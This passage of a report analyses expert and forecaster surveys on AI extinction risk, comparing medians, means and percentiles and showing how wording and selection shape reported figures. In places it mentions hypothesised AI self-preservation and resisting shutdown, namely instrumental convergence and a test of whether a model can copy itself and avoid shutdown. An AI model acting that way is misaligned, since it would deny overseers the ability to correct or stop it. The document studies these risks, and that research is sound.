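The median can also conceal a change in opinion. On the question about long-run outcomes, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two held much the same views as the full group. Answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts used in both years showed no comparable fall. The mean went from 15.7%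 to 16.2% on the general question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the one about control, though only about 150 researchers had answered each in 2022.

A separate team asked the question about long-run outcomes in 2019. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences took part, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

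AI Impacts has yet to publish the results of its 2024 survey. In October 2025, the survey's leader wrote in *FAQ*, a set of replies to critics, that the results were coming soon (Grace, 2025). That notice was still on the page in June 2026.

### Who took part in the AI Impacts survey

The response rate was 15%, so the results could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace thinks this had little effect on the median. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10% of participants had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5%.

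These arguments support the median more strongly than the mean. Suppose a tenth of the participants were deeply worried researchers whose answers averaged 60%, and that such researchers were twice as likely as others to respond. Correcting for this would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 14% but barely move the median, so a gap between the two would remain.

Some of the bias may run the other way. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and they gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to respond, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds.

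### The existential risk tournament of 2022

In the AI Impacts survey, researchers answered alone and spent a few minutes on each topic. The Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters exchange arguments before finalising their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers.

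The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. Participants also estimated the probability of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
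| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, and 200 times theirs for extinction by 2030. The tournament's well-known figure of 6% for experts covers extinction from all causes, not only AI.

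The AI experts' median is uncertain because only 29 of them took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for it, so a different set of 29 AI experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%. The paper quotes an interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks had a median of 2%, and 15 general experts on existential risk had a median of 4.75%.

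Individual forecasts were much further apart than these medians. Experts and superforecasters together gave 163 estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Among the other 156, the median was about 1%, the 5th percentile about one in a million and the 95th percentile 37%. The lowest was about one in 100 billion. There was no clear majority among the AI experts. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a thousand to near certainty.

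As in the survey about AI and epidemics, the high answers are further from the median than the low answers when measured in percentage points, but closer to it when measured as ratios. The 95th percentile is about 37 times the median, while the 5th percentile is less than one ten-thousandth of it.

One can see how much the pooling rule matters by converting each of the 156 forecasts into a constant annual risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100.

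| Pooling rule | Annual risk of extinction from AI | Equivalent risk over 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | About 9% |
| Median | 0.013% | About 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | About 0.4% |

Averaging the whole-period forecasts without converting them first would give a mean somewhat below 9%. Even so, the annual mean is 22 times the geometric mean of odds, compared with less than four times in the panel of ten. The figures also leave out the seven zeros. More than half the forecasts came from superforecasters, so a tournament with more AI experts would have produced higher results under every rule.

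### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of 2026

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT and the rapid progress that followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer source, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, participants estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That threshold is roughly 800 million deaths, which is short of extinction.

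Participants gave separate forecasts for worlds with slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow world, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
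|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get an overall estimate of the risk from the two rows, an official would have to judge how likely each kind of progress is. Someone who gave slow progress a 60% chance and rapid progress 40%, and ignored everything in between, would reach 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2% by 2100. Someone who thought rapid progress almost certain would end up close to 10%. Two officials could therefore accept the same expert figures and still plan for very different risks because they disagree about how fast the technology will progress.

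Participants also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

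The institute's summary gives no means or quartiles for these forecasts, so readers cannot tell how far the experts disagreed. The published median for the risk under rapid progress could have been 10% even if a quarter of the experts had put it at 40% or more. The summary does give an upper figure for cybercrime losses, which experts saw a one-in-four chance of reaching at least $93 billion a year by 2031 if progress was rapid.

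In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability for nearly the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, without any assumption about progress. That is higher than the 2026 panel's figure for a world of rapid progress. The difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the two groups had different members and the tournament had only about 30 AI experts.

### Groups that already take the risk seriously

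In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity, surveyed those who planned to attend. The published results cover 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

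The question was about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and did not mention AI. The answers therefore cover the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause, although many respondents' comments were about AI. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survived.

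Selection explains much of the gap between these answers and those of AI researchers in general, because people who think the danger is negligible seldom choose to work on it. The answers were also less skewed, with a mean only about 1.4 times the median, compared with 3.2 times on the general question in the AI Impacts survey. Nobody answered below 5%, which was the AI researchers' median, so a summary of this group's views could be alarming even without its high estimates.

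The Harvard audience described earlier was also self-selected, and its mean of 50.5% was higher still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* places the median in the 40–60% range. The event's organisers asked respondents to choose from ranges, whereas AI Impacts let researchers write any number. The organisers also added a phrase about AI developing "unimpeded", and respondents who took that to mean a world without new safety measures would have had reason to give higher estimates.

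### Answers from language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large.

This agreement adds little evidence about the risk because the models learned from overlapping collections of text that probably include the earlier surveys. The models referred to experts, polls, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk suggests that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Someone who consulted several models would usually get answers of up to about 16%, and would rarely see the estimates of 19% or more that at least a quarter of the AI researchers gave.

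When the models reasoned at maximum length instead of medium length, their best estimates hardly changed, but the upper ends of their stated 90% ranges rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models also gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is only a rough guide to ability, so this does not establish that more capable models give higher estimates.

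### Percentages, odds and examples

The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. Participants asked for a percentage gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Others first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first estimate amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 270.

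Both the examples and the format changed, so we cannot tell from the results which mattered more. Each version could also have anchored people's answers. Someone who thinks in whole percentages may not consider any figure between 0% and 1%, while someone who has just read about lightning may feel that extinction should be even less likely. Neither median clearly reflects the public's real opinion, and an official would be unwise to plan around either.

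Experts might be less susceptible. In a discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but the organisers did not test it by giving the experts both versions.

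The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored participants. It listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave a figure of 5%, and the AI experts' median of 3% was not far from that. The superforecasters had the same material but reached a median of 0.38%, so the list cannot have determined the answers, though it may have pulled both groups upwards.

A related worry about the AI Impacts survey is that researchers wrote "5%" when they meant something tiny. Grace doubts this, because a person who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. She accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for small fractions of a percent, but thinks this would not affect the median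 and would barely affect the mean. It would, however, greatly affect the geometric mean of odds.

### What the AI Impacts questions assumed

AI researchers' forecasts are sensitive to how questions are worded. In the 2023 survey, their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116. The two events are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording.

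Answers to the extinction questions show a smaller inconsistency. Estimates were higher for extinction caused by a failure to control AI than for extinction caused by AI in general, with a mean of 19.4% instead of 16.2% and a median of 10% instead of 5%. They should have been lower, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

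The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some of the survey's questions assumed that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every AI researcher expects. The question about long-run outcomes does make this assumption. A researcher who thought such machines had a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of causing an extremely bad outcome if they did, would have to answer 10%, even though they would put the overall risk at only 5%.

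Grace answers critics of the wording by pointing out that the survey used four versions of the question. Every researcher who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and all four versions had a median of 5% or 10%. The three versions directly about extinction or disempowerment did not include the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The fourth did, and it had the lowest mean, 9%, which is evidence against the idea that the assumption inflated the estimates. Its format may explain the low mean, because researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes and therefore had to consider good futures as well as terrible ones.

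Her reply is convincing for the median but less so for the high estimates. The mean, which depends most on the minority who gave high estimates, ranged from 9% to 19.4% depending on which of the same four questions was asked.

### Asking for worries instead of probabilities

In a British survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as a worry in response to an open-ended question. This is consistent with a median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because the 3% is the share of researchers who raised the risk, while the 5% is an estimate of the probability of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still mention misinformation or job losses first, since those seem much more likely and much closer.

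The AI Impacts survey gives some support to this explanation. When researchers rated 11 possible problems over the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Yet many researchers in the survey also gave extinction a chance of 10% or more. Although an open-ended question is useful for learning what is on researchers' minds, it is a poor way to estimate the probability they would give to a disaster they had not thought to mention.

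Grace notes that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than her own but had a response rate of only 4%. She has an interest in the comparison, but a low response rate makes it harder to know whom the answers represent.

Yes-or-no questions also lose information, because they do not record how likely each respondent thinks an outcome is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One researcher might call a 1% chance plausible, while another might require 20%. The answers show that a large minority took the possibility seriously, but they cannot be used to calculate a median or mean probability.

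### Extinction, disempowerment and smaller catastrophes

It is unclear how much of the AI Impacts figures refers to the death of everyone. Grace says the organisers included severe disempowerment because they were interested in anything that would effectively end humanity's future. She concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of the probability, since some researchers wrote about other outcomes in their comments. A researcher who gave extinction 1% and a permanent loss of human control 9% could answer 10%. The tournament's definition was much narrower, which may explain some of the gap between its results and those of AI Impacts.

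Lower thresholds for catastrophe produce much higher figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a large enough financial crash would count even if nobody died.

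The 2026 panel also estimated the probability of a still less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In 2022, superforecasters had given far lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts, but they gave slightly higher estimates for this event, so their low extinction estimates do not mean they expect AI to be harmless.

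## Who gives the high AI estimates, and how well they forecast

A minority that gives high estimates deserves extra weight if it understands the danger better than the rest of the panel, and less weight if its members joined the field or the panel because they were already worried, though both can be true of the same people.

Selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose 1,000 people study the same evidence about AI and their median estimate of the risk is 1%. They differ only through random error, which typically multiplies or divides the odds by about five. If the 50 with the highest estimates go on to work in AI safety, a survey of those 50 would find a median of about 19%, although they knew no more than the other 950. (The calculation assumes that the log odds follow a normal curve with a standard deviation equal to a factor of five.)

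Selection can also lower a group's estimates of AI risk. People who think AI is safe may be more willing to build it, and superforecasters earned their title on questions where dramatic change was rare.

### Familiarity and worry in Field's survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two-thirds were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project.

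Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and the answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

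At least a fifth of the sample belongs to both camps, because 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated.

Field found that the participants least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least worried. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down. Only 21% of participants knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another is scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among participants familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

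Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it, since learning about instrumental convergence would give people a reason to worry. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who think the subject is a waste of time may never learn its vocabulary. Nor does a correlation between knowing the terms and worrying show whether the ideas are sound, because people who know the terms of astrology are probably more likely to trust horoscopes, just as people who know the terms of immunology are probably more likely to trust vaccines.

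The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. A few safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If those seven all knew the term well, and familiarity made no difference among everyone else, the correlation would still be about −0.2.

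Field's survey included an experiment that could in principle distinguish between the two accounts. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance keeps estimates low, the warnings should have increased concern. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, and they had spent less than five minutes reading, so we can infer little from the result about the effect of months of study.

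The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5% even among researchers who had thought little about the subject, so unfamiliarity made no visible difference there either.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much more intensive test from April and May 2023. In this adversarial collaboration, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed.

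The organisers chose the sceptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

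Before the discussions, the sceptics read material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Participants then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

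The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Stage | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001%–3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
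| Worried | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4%–65% |
| Worried | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

Nearly all the movement in the medians came from the worried group. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had responded to AI more seriously than they expected after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a point under discussion, the rate at which other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A tenth corrected a typing error.)

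These results count against the idea that sceptics give low estimates because they have never heard the arguments. After a median of 80 hours, the sceptics could summarise the other side's case well, but their median estimate had barely moved and their mean had fallen slightly. The worried group may still know things that take years of technical work to learn. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

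The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the project cannot show how a typical superforecaster would respond. In the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, one reader noted that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been picked for scepticism, and that four months of discussion had hardly changed their views either. Another replied that a good record on geopolitical questions that resolve within a few months is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk, and that several members of the worried group had equally good records.

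Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the two camps still disagreed about

The sceptics expected about as much progress in AI as the worried group did. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the worried group. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

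The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period of 1,000 years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40% for a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". An official who saw only their 0.12% might wrongly conclude that they considered AI safe.

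The definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap before 2100. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%. The ratio between them fell from about 170 to 32, but a gap of 31 percentage points remained. The main definition also excludes futures in which AI takes control and most people survive. One reader of the summary thought that definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI.

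Participants found few events before 2030 that would settle the argument. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the typical pair of opponents, averaged over both possible answers.

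Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Karger and colleagues see signs of bias in the 2022 tournament. The participants most convinced that AI is dangerous gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other participants' long-range estimates. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

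The overestimates support the selection account, because they are what one would expect if worried people mostly talk to one another. The pattern in the forecasts is more ambiguous, because someone who thinks that only AI far beyond today's systems could kill everyone would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

### The tournament's first accuracy results

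In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It scores the forecasts from 2022 on 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose answers became known. The questions covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

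Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
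| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

The same improvement in language models probably lies behind all four results. Counted as a single surprise, they still favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', but only by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, the factor would be about 65.

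The experts' advantage in forecasting AI may come partly from a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from new technology, and not only from insight into AI. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where the experts were further from the truth. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million.

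Experts and forecasters both underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest, but accounts differ on which group did worse. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, began collecting forecasts of AI scores on MATH and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and continued to do so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

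The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. With 169 participants, a correlation of 0.25 would probably have been detectable, but 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, so a weaker link could have been missed.

The questions may also have favoured people who expect continuity. Two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. The institute attributes this partly to slow trends and to unlikely events that did not occur. A test of this kind can hardly identify who would foresee a sudden break.

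### How forecasts of AI progress have changed since

In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeated a question from its first survey, in summer 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), level 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

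The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half. About three-quarters of these participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

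The panel also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The question was new to the panel, so these dates are not revisions of earlier forecasts.

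On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, one model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

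Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked the predictions of several well-known forecasters and found that most moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also reports slightly earlier dates. A planner who relied on any one of these updates could have misread the trend.

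### From faster progress to a higher risk

Underestimating the speed of AI progress does not necessarily mean underestimating the risk of extinction. Someone who misjudges when AI will win a mathematics medal could still be right that it will not kill everyone. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, and the 38 questions could not provide one.

The speed of AI progress still matters if faster progress makes a disaster more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert medians for a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. An official who accepts these figures and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise the overall risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. This is a substantial increase, but it is in the risk that a tenth of humanity dies, and the conditional figures are untested opinions.

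How much a low estimate should rise depends on why it was low. A forecaster who thought the danger was centuries away should now raise their estimate considerably. One who already expected powerful AI well before 2100, but thought that killing every human would be very difficult or that governments would step in, has learned much less from the test scores. Three of the worried participants even lowered their estimates in 2023, because faster progress can prompt a stronger response.

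The accuracy results therefore do not show which group to believe about extinction. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on all 38 questions would give experts and superforecasters almost equal weight, while weighting them by the four AI results would give experts more. Neither weighting would justify ignoring either group's estimates.

Suppose an official treats the two camps in the adversarial collaboration as rival hypotheses, with final medians of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried camp. If the official gives the worried camp a 10% chance of being right, the combined estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% = 2.1%. An estimate below 1% would require putting that chance below about 4%, and nothing in the forecasting record supports such confidence in the sceptics. Adopting the full 20% would require equal confidence that the sceptics are wrong, although they knew the arguments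 and came mostly from a group that had forecast about as accurately as the experts.

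## How to report skewed estimates of catastrophic AI risk

Most officials and voters learn what experts think about AI risk from a news story or the summary of a long report. If the writer leaves out the figures that show experts fall into two camps, these readers may not know there are two views to weigh.

### What readers see now

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the AI Impacts survey in early January 2024 all reported that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The median was indeed 5%, but people who saw only the headlines did not learn that the mean was 16.2%, that 47% of the researchers had answered 10% or more, or that the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

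In September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned of human extinction, news coverage relied more on individuals. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A "meaningful risk" could be 1% or 30%, much like the "strong possibility" in the 1976 swine flu memo.

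*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the estimates of well-known people. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but thought catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The list doesn't show how common high estimates are. Every number on it is 10% or more, whereas 53% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered below 10%. Scribner does warn readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that people mean different things by "doom".

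The article also has a chart with a single figure for each kind of risk, such as 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. These figures come from the study of 272 experts, in which a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a large enough financial loss. Because the headline is about AI killing everyone, a reader could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction by 2030.

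Other stories report what experts want rather than what they expect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher might favour this because of job losses or misuse, so the result doesn't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a related question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about which pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one. The two questions differ too much to show whether opinion has changed.

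Governments initiated their own assessment at a summit in 2023. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on the likelihood of losing control of AI. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think that even human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. This helps explain the disagreement, but they don't quantify it, so the reader cannot tell whether one in 20 experts or half of them consider extinction plausible.

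The executive summary leaves out this disagreement, although it mentions that economists disagree about AI's effect on jobs. It states that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, which both camps could accept. A minister who read only the summary would not learn that experts disagree about the risk of extinction. The omission removes the sceptics' view along with the high estimates, so it hides the range of opinion without clearly making the risk look smaller.

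Claims about "current" AI also go out of date quickly. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, one model had passed three hours on METR's measure.

### What each choice shows and hides

A few careless or exaggerated answers have little effect on a median, but readers may mistake it for a consensus. A mean reflects the high minority's answers, though readers may take it for the typical expert's opinion. Reporting both shows that the answers are skewed, but not how many experts gave high answers or how high those answers were. If 80% of a panel answered 5% and the rest answered 61%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. The same two figures would result if 60% answered 5% and the rest 33%.

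Percentiles distinguish these panels. The 75th percentile is 5% in the first and 33% in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Readers may forget that such a range describes only the spread of opinion. It also excludes the highest quarter of answers, so a report also needs the 90th or 95th percentile.

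The share of experts whose estimates meet a threshold is easier to understand, and it shows how many experts give high estimates. But the choice of threshold can change the impression readers get. When researchers in the AI Impacts survey considered the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about 10% gave it at least 25%. One reporter could write that most researchers see a substantial risk of disaster, and another that about nine in ten put the risk below 25%. Giving the shares for several thresholds makes this kind of selective reporting harder.

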